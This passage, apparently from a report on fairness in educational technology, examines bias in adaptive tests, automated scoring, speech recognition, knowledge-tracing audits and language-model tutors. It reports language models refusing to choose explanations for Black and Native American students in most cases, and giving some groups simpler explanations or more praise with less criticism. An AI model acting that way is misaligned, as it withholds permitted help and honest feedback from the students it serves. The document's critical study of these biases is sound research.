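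Bias checks miss some groups because the data does not record who belongs to them, as in the Eedi data. NWEA checks for DIF by gender and race, and in 2024–25 it found negligible DIF in roughly 85–94% of maths questions. But school districts do not have to tell NWEA which students are English learners or have a disability, and many do not, so its published analysis cannot show whether wordy questions disadvantage students like Rosa.

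### What test developers can say in reply

Developers try to remove unfair questions before any student sees them. At least two content specialists and a copy editor review each NWEA question, using a checklist that covers idioms, unnecessary phrases, stereotypes and knowledge that some children may lack. Smarter Balanced advises its writers to write maths problems about pencils and books rather than kitchen appliances, because children's homes differ more than their classrooms do. It also warns about English words that look like Spanish words with different meanings, such as "large" and *largo* (long). Specialists then examine any question with large DIF and decide whether to keep it.

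Reviews continue after a test is in use. An earlier edition of Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* reports that eleven interim tests were changed in 2021–22 because of potentially sensitive content. Developers also offer versions for particular groups. Smarter Balanced has maths tests in Spanish, in American Sign Language and with translated glossaries, and NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report Spanish Addendum 2025* describes Spanish versions of its maths and reading tests.

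Adaptive tests also have an important advantage for low scorers. In the Rasch model, the typical random error in a score is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum P(1-P)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the questions and $P$ is the student's chance of answering each one correctly. A question reveals most when that chance is 50%. Consider a student whose ability is 2 units below the difficulty of a fixed 40-question test. She has a 12% chance on each question, so the random error in her score is about 4.9 points on NWEA's scale. In an adaptive test of the same length with well-matched questions, it is only 3.2 points. The fixed test would need about 95 questions to be as precise.

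NWEA's results fit this theory fairly well. The error in MAP Growth scores is about the same at most levels of ability and only slightly larger at the extremes.

An adaptive test can measure low-scoring students less precisely than high-scoring ones. Among eighth-graders who took the Smarter Balanced maths test in Spanish, the typical error was 79 points for the lowest-scoring quarter and 39 for the highest. The standard deviation of scores across the whole group was 93 points, so the scores are a poor guide to how the weakest students differ from one another. Smarter Balanced attributes the larger errors to the students' low scores rather than to the Spanish version. A likely cause is a shortage of easy questions, since an adaptive test can choose only from the questions it has.

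More precision does not remove bias, either. The standard error measures only random variation, so a test full of wordy questions could give Rosa a biased score of 202 with a very small standard error.

### Automated scoring of written answers

An adaptive system that asks students to write needs to mark their answers quickly. Developers usually train a model to do this, using answers that people have already scored, and most of those answers come from fluent English speakers.

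Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested whether this matters for 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on four sets of answers of equal size for each question: from English learners only, from other students only, from both groups in their natural proportions, and from both in equal numbers. Human scorers had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The table shows the typical gap between the average scores of other students and English learners:

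| English learners' answers available per question | Human scorers | Natural mix | Equal mix | English learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| About 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| About 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 or more answers from English learners, no model's gap differed significantly from that of the human scorers. With only 200, the model trained on the equal mix and the one trained on English learners alone had significantly smaller gaps than the human scorers. The smaller gap did not make scoring fairer, at least for the model trained on English learners alone, because its typical accuracy was just 54%, compared with 76% for the natural mix. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same score.

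Guo and colleagues conclude that automated scoring is unbiased when there is enough data. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured accuracy for all students together. About 15% of the students were English learners. If a model scored 80% of other students' answers correctly but only 70% of English learners' answers, its overall accuracy would still be 78.5%. Their comparison of score gaps between the two groups would reveal such errors only if the errors mostly raised or mostly lowered English learners' scores.

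Human scores are also an imperfect standard. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which a writing scorer reproduced human scorers' bias against English learners but showed none of its own.

Essays may be harder to score fairly than short science answers, because the scorer is partly judging the quality of the language. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, found that two widely used types of model scored the more proficient second-language writers too low. They attribute this to the models treating surface errors as signs of weak writing. An adaptive test that used such a scorer would hold back the second-language students who are most ready for harder work.

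*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender or language in scoring essays for a French proficiency test. It did find a small language bias among essays on which the human scorers agreed only weakly. A program could send such essays to a person, though the person's score might be no more reliable.

California combines automated and human scoring in its state tests of English and maths. According to the California Department of Education's *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026), human scorers do not see students' names, expert scorers mark a tenth of the hand-scored answers a second time, and supervisors dismiss anyone who remains biased after feedback. But the scoring rules still exclude some students. A maths explanation written in Vietnamese counts as unscorable even if the maths is good, because scorers can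 mark only explanations in English or Spanish.

### Speech recognition in reading programs

Some reading programs use speech recognition to count how many words of a text a child reads aloud correctly in a minute. Suppose two children each read 95 words correctly, but the software fails to recognise 5% of the first child's correct words and 15% of the second's. It will count about 90 correct words for the first child and 81 for the second. A program that gives extra phonics lessons to children who score below 85 would give them only to the second child, even though both read equally well.

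Differences in speech recognition accuracy between speakers are well documented for adults. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These figures are for older systems and free conversation, so they can't be applied directly to a child reading a known text.

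*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) distinguishes speech recognition errors that come from pronunciation from those that come from grammar. Pronunciation probably matters more when a child reads aloud, because the text supplies the grammar. A child whose dialect drops the final sound of "walked" may understand the past tense, but the program may transcribe the word as "walk" and record a mistake.

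Similar errors can affect second-language speakers. Baker and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that automated tests of spoken English may underrate learners from some countries, who could lose a university place as a result.

Children's speech is harder for software to recognise than adults' speech, and recordings are scarcest in languages that few companies work on. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a speech recogniser developed for children who read in Bambara, a West African language. Earlier Bambara datasets covered spontaneous speech, radio and formal reading, but not children reading aloud.

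Commercial reading programs already use speech recognition to assess reading in classrooms on a large scale, but according to *KIRA* (2026), which presents a new screening system for children, the companies behind them have not disclosed how they trained their recognisers or how well these perform on standard tests. A school that uses one of these programs therefore cannot independently check whether a child flagged as a weak reader has trouble reading or whether the software has misrecognised the child's speech.

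## Do the models predict some groups of students less accurately?

An initial test mainly affects where a student starts. After that, the program depends on its knowledge-tracing model, which predicts how she will do on each new exercise. Researchers can compare these predictions with answers students have already given, separately for each group. In some of these audits, models predicted lower-income students' answers slightly less accurately, while in others there was almost no difference between groups.

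### What ABROCA measures

AUC is the area under one ROC curve, and ABROCA is the area between two. To plot a point on a curve, an auditor picks a cut-off and counts every prediction above it as "correct". She then works out the share of actual correct answers above the cut-off, and the share of incorrect ones. In the earlier explanation of AUC, the three correct answers had predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two incorrect ones had 0.6 and 0.3. Two of the three correct answers and one of the two incorrect ones are above a cut-off of 0.5, so the point is at 0.5 on the horizontal axis (incorrect answers) and 0.67 on the vertical axis (correct answers).

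Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0 traces a line from the bottom left corner to the top right. A model that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal, and a good model gives a curve that bulges towards the top left. The auditor draws one curve for each group on the same graph and measures the area of the strip between them:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| R_a(x) - R_b(x) \right| dx$$

Here $R_a(x)$ and $R_b(x)$ are the heights of the curves for groups $a$ and $b$ at point $x$ on the horizontal axis.

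Gardner and colleagues proposed ABROCA in their 2019 study of online courses because two curves can cross and still have the same AUC. Suppose the curve for city students is 0.04 higher than the curve for rural students over the left half of the graph and 0.04 lower over the right half. The two AUCs are equal, but ABROCA is 0.04. The left half corresponds to high cut-offs, so a program that acts only on very confident predictions would make more mistakes about rural students, and comparing AUCs would not reveal this.

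The areas on either side of a crossing add up instead of cancelling out, so ABROCA is never smaller than the difference in AUC.

### How small samples produce gaps by chance

ABROCA cannot fall below zero, so if a model is equally accurate for two groups, any chance difference between their curves raises it. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated audits of such a model. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test answers, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 answers, only about one audit in 40 gave a figure below 0.03, so almost every auditor would have reported a gap that did not exist.

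Unbalanced data made ABROCA higher and more erratic. This happened when one group supplied 90% of the answers or when 90% of the answers had the same result, and the problem was worst when both were true. Audits of small minorities often involve data like this.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a permutation test to distinguish real gaps from those due to chance. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels and recalculates ABROCA many times. Because the shuffled labels no longer reflect students' actual groups, the results show how large ABROCA can be by chance alone. If only 1 shuffle in 100 gives a figure as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

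The test prevents most false alarms, but it can miss real gaps. With 1,000 answers split evenly between two groups, it reached the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Even 2,000 answers were too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, or a difference of 0.1 when the data was unbalanced. A study of that size that reports "no significant bias" may therefore be very weak evidence that there is no gap. Borchers suggests this could be one reason audits disagree.

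### An audit of four neural networks

Dang and colleagues' audit, from September 2026, used far more data. They trained four neural-network models on 15.9 million answers from Eedi and tested them on students who were not in the training data. The test included about 253,000 answers from students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium and 916,000 from students recorded as not eligible. The eligibility status of most other students is missing.

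The models differ in how they use a student's past answers. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) updates a running summary after each answer. DKVMN keeps a separate memory for each of several concepts. SAKT weights each past answer by its relevance to the next exercise. AKT does the same but gives older answers less weight and learns a difficulty for each question.

| Model | AUC, all students | ABROCA, poorer v other students | AUC difference for poorer students | ABROCA, boys v girls |
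|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.003 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | −0.023 | 0.004 |

All four models predicted poorer students' answers less accurately. ABROCA equals the difference in AUC to three decimal places, so the two groups' ROC curves hardly cross, and the models were less accurate for poorer students at practically every cut-off. The gap between boys and girls was close to zero.

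One student's answers tend to resemble each other, so 150 answers from one student contain less information than one answer each from 150 students. Dang and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels between students, not between individual answers. None of 200 shuffles produced a poverty gap as large as the real one for any model. They also used bootstrapping, which draws students at random from the test set, with repeats, to see how much the result depends on which students are in it. The 95% interval ran from 0.012 or 0.013 to 0.025 for the first three models and from 0.016 to 0.030 for AKT. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which students were labelled, though the missing labels could still distort the result.

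A cruder measure made the difference look much larger. When Dang and colleagues turned each prediction into a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5, the share of "yes" predictions differed by 11 percentage points between the groups, while actual success rates differed by only 7 points (53% against 60%). This alone does not show that the models underestimated poorer students, because a cut-off exaggerates small differences. If every poorer student had a prediction of 0.49 and everyone else had 0.51, the same measure would show a difference of 100 points.

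### A different pattern at the Open University

The second dataset, from Britain's Open University, gave almost the opposite result. All four models predicted women's results less accurately than men's, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students from poorer and richer areas, or by disability or earlier education.

Dang and colleagues ran 44 such comparisons across the two datasets. If there were no real gaps, about two would still look significant at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the gender gap remained significant in three of the four models, but several differences by age were no longer significant.

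This dataset is also a weaker test of knowledge tracing because each student contributes only seven or eight results, and these are scores on whole assessments, not answers to exercises. The absence of a disability gap is particularly uncertain. With about 2,400 results from disabled students, the usual margin of error on their AUC is roughly 1.5 percentage points, even assuming every result is independent. The audit could easily have missed a gap as large as the one for poorer students on Eedi.

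The conclusion also depended on what counted as a correct answer. An assessment has a score out of 100, and Dang and colleagues treated 70 or more as correct. They then tried two other limits:

| Score that counts as correct | ABROCA, women v men | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the official pass mark) | 0.032–0.039 | For all four models |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014 | For none |
| 70 | 0.015–0.019 | For all four models |

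These tests omit the correction for multiple comparisons. At the limit of 40, but not at 70, there was also a significant gap between poorer and other areas. About 96% of results were passes at the limit of 40, and such an imbalance inflates ABROCA. An auditor who had chosen only one limit could have reported a large gender gap, a small one or none.

### Why the most accurate model had the largest gap

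On Eedi, AKT was about 4 points more accurate than the other models but also had the largest poverty gap. To check whether AKT's larger gap was due to chance, Dang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of students and calculated AKT's and DKT's gaps in each. AKT's gap was larger by 0.005 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.0025 to 0.0068. Training each model three times from different random starting points hardly changed the figures.

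Dang and colleagues suspected that AKT's results differed from the other models' because AKT learns the difficulty of individual questions. The other models use only the skill a question tests, so they treat an easy and a hard question on adding fractions as the same. Eedi has 27,613 questions for 296 skills, or about 93 per skill. When they removed only the difficulty component from AKT, its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its poverty gap from 0.023 to 0.018, both about the same as DKT's.

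So the difficulty component both raises accuracy and widens the gap. It is less clear why the gap widens. Dang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difficulty numbers may partly reflect which students saw which questions. Differential item functioning could also widen the gap, because each question has a single difficulty number, learned mostly from better-off students, that may fit poorer students less well.

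AKT predicts answers better than DKT for both disadvantaged and better-off students, but the improvement is slightly larger for the better-off. If AUC for the better-off students rose by about 4.2 points, as it did for all students together, it rose by about 3.7 points for the disadvantaged students. Dang and colleagues write that disadvantaged students "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy, which is misleading if it suggests that AKT predicts their answers worse than the other models do. Going back to DKT to narrow the gap would make predictions worse for both groups.

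### Two attempts to remove the gap

Dang and colleagues tried two common remedies. The first, the reweighting described earlier, left the gap unchanged. The second was adversarial training, in which a smaller network learns to predict a student's group from the main model's internal state. The main model learns to predict answers while making the smaller network's predictions fail, so that it cannot use information about which students are poor.

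On Eedi, the second network did no better than chance, as intended, but the poverty gap stayed at 0.018 for DKT and DKVMN and at 0.023 for AKT, and rose from 0.018 to 0.019 for SAKT. Overall AUC fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

On the Open University data, adversarial training reduced AKT's gender gap from 0.019 to 0.004, but the new predictions were so noisy that the reduction was not statistically significant. AKT's overall AUC also fell from 0.839 to 0.711. The other three models stayed accurate, but their gaps remained. With weaker settings, the gaps hardly changed in any model.

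A fault in the method is an unlikely explanation, because the second network did learn to identify gender in two of the models when it had a weak setting. More likely, the gap does not come from the models' use of group membership. For example, poorer students on Eedi had 148 answers each in the test set, compared with 180 for other labelled students, so the models usually had a shorter history to work from, and hiding students' backgrounds would not change that.

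Part of the gap may arise because poorer students' answers are harder to predict, even for a perfect model. AUC depends on how much students' chances of success vary, as well as on the quality of the model. Suppose that half of one group's answers have a 90% chance of being correct and the other half a 10% chance. A model that predicts these chances exactly has an AUC of 0.90. If the chances in another group are 60% and 40%, a perfect model has an AUC of only 0.60. A lower maximum AUC for poorer students might also explain why the gap grew with accuracy, since a better model comes closer to each group's maximum.

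### Maths students who find reading difficult

An average over hundreds of skills can hide larger problems in a few of them. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues looked for such problems in two years of MATHia records from 8,549 students in one north-eastern school district. MATHia is a descendant of the Cognitive Tutors, and more than 500,000 American students use it.

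The researchers estimated students' reading ability without giving them a reading test. They used an existing model that predicts a student's result in the state English test from data on her first session in MATHia, such as how often she gets a step right at the first attempt and how many hints she requests. They classed the quarter of students with the lowest predictions in each grade as "emerging readers". This group probably includes students who are still learning English and students with reading disabilities. It may also include good readers who were slow to get used to the program.

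The table compares how often each group answered correctly at the first attempt with the average prediction from Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT):

| School year | Group | Actual success | Predicted success | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Emerging readers | 68.7% | 70.8% | +2.1 |
| 2021–22 | Other students | 77.6% | 75.2% | −2.4 |
| 2022–23 | Emerging readers | 67.3% | 67.9% | +0.6 |
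| 2022–23 | Other students | 74.8% | 73.3% | −1.5 |

The model overestimated emerging readers and underestimated everyone else, much as the pooled model in the simulations overestimated slow learners. The typical size of the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so an auditor who measured only size would have missed the difference in direction.

Stinar and colleagues also report a bias against emerging readers, because the model predicted success less often for them. These students did succeed less often, and in 2021–22 the model understated the gap, predicting a difference of 4.4 points when the actual difference was 8.9.

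The gap in predicted success between emerging readers and other students varied greatly by skill. The share of students the model predicted to succeed was 26 percentage points lower for emerging readers on "apply exponent", but only 1 point lower on "geometric transform". It was lower for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 most common skills. Reweighting the data did not change these results. The figures measure predicted success, not accuracy, so some of the 26-point gap may reflect a real difference in what students could do.

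An average can hide this kind of problem. Suppose a model underestimates emerging readers by 20 points on one skill with wordy questions and is right about nine other skills. The average error is 2 points, which looks harmless. If the model also overestimates them by 20 points on a second skill, the average error is zero. But the program decides separately for each skill when to stop practice, so a student gets too much practice on the first skill and too little on the second.

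Dang and colleagues found something similar on Eedi when they calculated AKT's poverty gap separately for 195 skills. The median gap was 0.029, and the largest was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. But many skills had only a few hundred answers from poorer students, so chance alone would produce a median of 0.018. After a correction for multiple tests, 39 skills still had a significant gap, though this is an upper limit because the test for single skills treated all answers as independent.

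### Audits that found little or no gap

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) also studied MATHia but found almost equal accuracy across groups. It used a year of records from 5,856 students at 12 schools in a small north-eastern city. The students solved an average of about 1,400 problem steps each.

| Group | AUC for the group | AUC for other students |
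|---|---|---|
| English learners | 0.790 | 0.780 |
| Students with special needs | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| Poorer students | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| Girls | 0.783 | 0.782 |

The model was slightly more accurate for each typically under-served group in the table than for other students. AUC was 0.783 for Black students, 0.785 for Hispanic students and 0.780 for white students. Asian students had the lowest AUC, 0.769, but there were only 132 of them.

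Zambrano and colleagues also looked at combinations of characteristics, since a model might work well for girls and for English learners but badly for girls who are learning English. The best- and worst-predicted combinations differed by 0.033. They left out combinations with fewer than ten students, so the results don't cover Native American students, of whom the district had only four.

The researchers give several reasons why the gaps were so small. The dataset was large, and all the students attended schools in the same district, so they may have had similar lessons whatever their background. MATHia's developers had also spent more than two decades adjusting its content to suit BKT, for example by changing questions where the model predicted students' answers badly. A newer program that uses the same model might have larger gaps.

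Another possible reason is that poorer students were the majority in this district, at 72%, but made up only 25% of those with a known status in the Eedi test set. The models also differed, and nobody has yet tested BKT and the four neural networks on the same students in an audit of this kind. We therefore cannot tell whether the poverty gap on Eedi comes from the models, the platform or the students.

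The results do not contradict those of Stinar and colleagues, who also used MATHia. Zambrano and colleagues compared AUC, which would not change if the model overestimated every English learner by 2 points. They showed that the model ranks answers about equally well for most groups in one district, so their conclusion that these models "can be fairly used for diverse students at scale" is too broad.

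*Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared Duolingo users in developed and developing countries. For a model based on decision trees, the gap between the two groups, measured by ABROCA, was 0.003 to 0.015, depending on the course. The gap between people who used a phone and people who used the website was larger, at 0.023 to 0.034, perhaps because people practise differently on a phone. Tang and colleagues did not test whether any of these gaps were larger than chance would produce.

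*Exploring Fairness in an Adaptive Learning Platform* describes research by Discovery Education, in partnership with the Gates Foundation, on DreamBox Math, which Discovery Education sells. The study covers 7,707 students in grades 3 to 6 in one American district and examines how ethnicity, class size, use of the program and lesson difficulty affect students' success in DreamBox lessons. The company's public summary gives no results, so it doesn't show whether there is a gap between groups. The listed factors also leave out poverty, disability and home language. Success is measured by whether students pass DreamBox's own lessons, so a program that made lessons too easy for one group could appear to serve that group well.

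### What a two-point gap could mean for a student's practice

If AUC is two points lower, the model ranks two more of every 100 pairs of answers in the wrong order. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested three models trained on Eedi data. When the models left the most uncertain fifth of their predictions to a teacher, AUC for the rest rose by 1.9 to 2.4 points. The poverty gap in AUC on Eedi is about as large as this gain.

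Whether this matters depends on how the program uses its predictions. Suppose it skips exercises that it predicts a student will get right, with a cut-off that skips half of those she would get right. If the predictions for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.77 will also skip about 15 of every 100 exercises that she would have got wrong. With an AUC of 0.75, it will skip about 17. The typical poorer student in the Eedi test set answered 148 questions and got about 70 wrong. With the lower AUC, she would miss one or two useful exercises that she would have been given with the higher one.

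This loss is small, but it would be uneven if the errors were concentrated in a few skills. With an AUC of 0.65 on one skill, the program would skip 29 of every 100 exercises the student needed, almost twice as many as with an AUC of 0.77.

Predictions can also be too high or too low overall, which AUC does not detect, and this could matter at least as much. The predictions for emerging readers in 2021–22 overestimated their chance of success by 2.1 percentage points. With the BKT values from Rosa's example, that corresponds to overestimating their chance of knowing the skill by about 2.8 points. If the error were the same at the mastery threshold, about 8 in 100 such students would stop without knowing the skill, instead of 5. One more correct answer before stopping would make up the difference.

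None of these audits shows that any student learned less. Dang and colleagues trained their models on old records, so the models never chose an exercise for the students in the study. They explicitly do not claim that students were harmed, because that would require studying the decisions that follow from the predictions. Earlier simulations also showed that students can be taught very unequally even when AUC is the same for every group, or equally well when it differs.

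When a program is already in use, its records may not show the most harmful errors. If MATHia wrongly marks a skill as mastered, it stops giving Rosa exercises on it. She then gives no further answers on that skill, so an audit of recorded answers will not detect the mistake. To find it, researchers would have to test students after practice has ended. To find out whether a more accurate model would have helped, they would also have to randomly assign students to different models and compare how much each group learned.

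## Do language-model tutors teach some students differently?

The audits of knowledge tracing compared a model's predictions with students' recorded answers. A tutor built on a large language model may not make such predictions, so researchers have to compare what it writes to different students.

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it mostly on general text, such as websites and books, so it can explain fractions without any records of students practising them. But this text contains stereotypes about who is good at maths, and far more of it is in English than in most other languages.

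*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) describes a tutor for a programming course. Before it writes feedback, the model receives the problem, the student's current code, the results of automatic tests and her earlier attempts, but no estimate of how well she knows each skill. Some teachers also describe the student in the model's instructions.

Bayesian knowledge tracing would record only whether Rosa's answer was right. A language-model tutor also receives her message, so her spelling, her name or a Spanish word can change the reply.

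### How unequal teaching can arise

A language-model tutor may reproduce stereotypes about a student's identity, whether the student's profile states it or the model infers it. For example, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that the model made larger errors when scoring non-native speakers' essays if it had correctly identified the writers as non-native.

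The model may also be worse at tutoring in some languages and dialects. English makes up about 43% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Telugu, an Indian language with about 96 million speakers, makes up 0.02%.

Students also differ in how they ask for help. If Rosa writes "I don't get the bottom", she might mean that she can't find a common denominator or that she doesn't know what a denominator is, and a good human tutor would ask which. *SIT-Eval* (2026) tested language models on 12 teaching rules written by experts, one of which was to clarify ambiguous messages. The models followed that rule 11% of the time on average (range 2% to 47%) and usually guessed instead. A student who lacks the technical terms may therefore get a good explanation of the wrong thing. A student who writes nothing gives the tutor little information, whereas a conventional program can update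 its estimate of what the student knows after every exercise. These differences could plausibly produce a benefit gap, but an average for all messages doesn't show which students lose out.

### Changing only the description of the student

In the standard experiment, researchers send a model the same question many times and change only the description of the student. If the replies differ more than replies to identical messages normally do, the description must be the cause.

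Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine models with 27 student descriptions covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. The models chose between ready-made explanations at different levels in one task and wrote their own in another. The explanations differed most by income and disability, and least by sex and race. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student an example about swapping apples for oranges and a high-income student one about international business.

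The differences did not always follow stereotypes. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for others, but wrote simpler explanations for them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation for Black and Native American students in more than 90% of cases, compared with under 20% for every other group.

*Compounding Disadvantage* used a similar method with four models and combined several characteristics in each student profile. It measured the reading level of the explanations in American school grades, averaging three readability formulas. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.2 for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones. It wrote at grade 11.3 for non-disabled American students and 10.6 for disabled ones. Race and caste made no significant difference in most comparisons. The gap reached 2.55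 grades between the most and least privileged combinations of characteristics.

Readability formulas measure the language of an explanation, and only indirectly its content. One of the three, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, is

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Shortening the average sentence from 20 words to 14 lowers this grade by 2.3, even if the maths stays the same.

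An extreme example from the study shows why a lower grade level can still matter. Qwen 2.5, an open model, explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 for a privileged student at an elite college and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student at a state college. Both replies had the same length limit, but only the first reached the answer, a phase angle of 60 degrees. The second used up its space on basic concepts.

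But the first explanation also contains a mistake. It subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. In an alternating-current circuit like this one, the correct figure is about 173 volts. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer, but a student who copied the method could get the next problem wrong.

### Bias or suitable adaptation?

A simpler explanation may be what a student needs. Poorer students score lower on average, so a tutor told only that a student is poor might reasonably start at a slightly lower level. The instructions in these experiments come close to asking for this. Weissburg and colleagues gave the model a single characteristic and asked for an explanation that suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge".

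However, an average is a poor guide to one student. As the PISA results showed, most disadvantaged students are not low performers. The label "disabled" is an even poorer guide to what a student knows, since it covers both a wheelchair user with top marks and a student with a severe learning disability. GPT-4o also does not appear to have judged need consistently, because it chose harder texts for disabled students but wrote easier ones for them.

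*Compounding Disadvantage* found that language models gave disadvantaged students simpler explanations even when their profiles contained evidence of ability. Students at the Indian Institutes of Technology have passed a highly competitive entrance exam, but poorer students from disadvantaged castes there still got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those for their privileged classmates.

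Adapting to a student's language is easier to justify, because simpler English may help a student who has limited English, as the paper acknowledges. But its profiles stated only the language of a student's schooling, which does not reliably indicate how well she reads English now.

A better test would give the model a student's recent work as well as her background. If Rosa has just solved ten fraction problems, her parents' income should not affect how the model explains the next one. Experiments on essay feedback come closer, because the model is given the student's writing.

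### Different feedback on the same essay

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They gave the models each essay several times, sometimes with no description of the writer and sometimes with a sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

For each description, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback from feedback for a comparison group. They then measured how much of the feedback consisted of these words, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic:

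| Description of the writer | Some of the typical words | Share with no description | Change with the description, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.9% | +3.8 |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | +4.3 |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | +2.0 |
| Black | experience, powerful, systemic | 1.0% | +1.9 |
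| Female | love, feel, empathy | 6.1% | +0.6 |

In every 100 words of feedback, a student described as an English learner would see about nine of the words typical for that group, instead of five, and fewer words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning". The essay contained the same spelling mistakes and weak arguments whoever was said to have written it, so the label alone shifted the feedback from her ideas towards her grammar.

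Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were more common in that feedback, which partly determines the direction of these changes. The sizes of the changes are more informative, but word counts can't show whether the advice was worse. An English learner might welcome more help with verb tenses, but giving a Hispanic student more advice about English because of her ethnicity is harder to defend.

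Praise can also be a disadvantage, because a student who hears only that her story is powerful may not learn how to improve it. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less criticism than their counterparts. Tan and colleagues compare this with human teachers, who are known to sometimes hold back criticism from minority students for fear of seeming racist.

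### Differences over a whole conversation

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in tutoring conversations with a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry. A small Llama model played the student and had the same instructions every time. Only the description of the student in the tutor's instructions changed, for example from "native-born" to "immigrant". Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a clear next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone.

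For each of these, the researchers compared the two versions of every conversation using

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

where $W^+$ adds up the cases in which one group got a higher score, $W^-$ adds up those in which the other group did, and larger differences count for more. If 100 conversations differed by equal amounts, and 60 of them favoured native speakers, $r$ would be 0.2.

The largest gaps were in physics, between students with different first languages and immigration backgrounds. The average size of $r$ for first language was 0.28 for a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller. In all three subjects, a small model trained for tutoring had larger language gaps than the general model it was based on.

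These averages ignore the sign of $r$, so they do not show which group got the better teaching. Chance can also push them above zero, as it can with ABROCA. GPT-5 mini tutored on 150 physics questions, and if the two versions scored differently on half of them, chance alone would give an average of about 0.1, the level that Zhao and colleagues treat as practically meaningful. With 15 pairs of conversations, the minimum they accepted, chance would give about 0.3. Many of the smaller gaps could therefore be noise, though the largest may well be real.

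### Tutoring in other languages and dialects

For languages, researchers can measure directly whether the tutoring works. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, had six models tutor a weaker model that had made a mistake in a maths problem. The tutor had to lead this simulated student to the right answer without giving it away. Its score was

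$$\text{score} = \frac{2sa}{s+a}$$

where $s$ is the share of conversations in which the student reached the answer and $a$ is the share in which she did so without the tutor revealing it. Here are the results for three of the models:

| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.7% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Arabic | 91.4% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Ukrainian | 91.2% | 81.2% | 91.5% |
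| Hindi | 90.5% | 72.2% | 92.7% |
| Farsi | 85.6% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Telugu | 50.1% | 58.9% | 39.5% |
| Czech | 43.8% | 70.2% | 44.1% |

When GPT-4o tutored in Telugu, the student reached the answer in 77.5% of conversations, but in only 37% without being told it. In English, the figures were 96% and 93.5%. A Telugu speaker would have had to work out the answer herself much less often than an English speaker.

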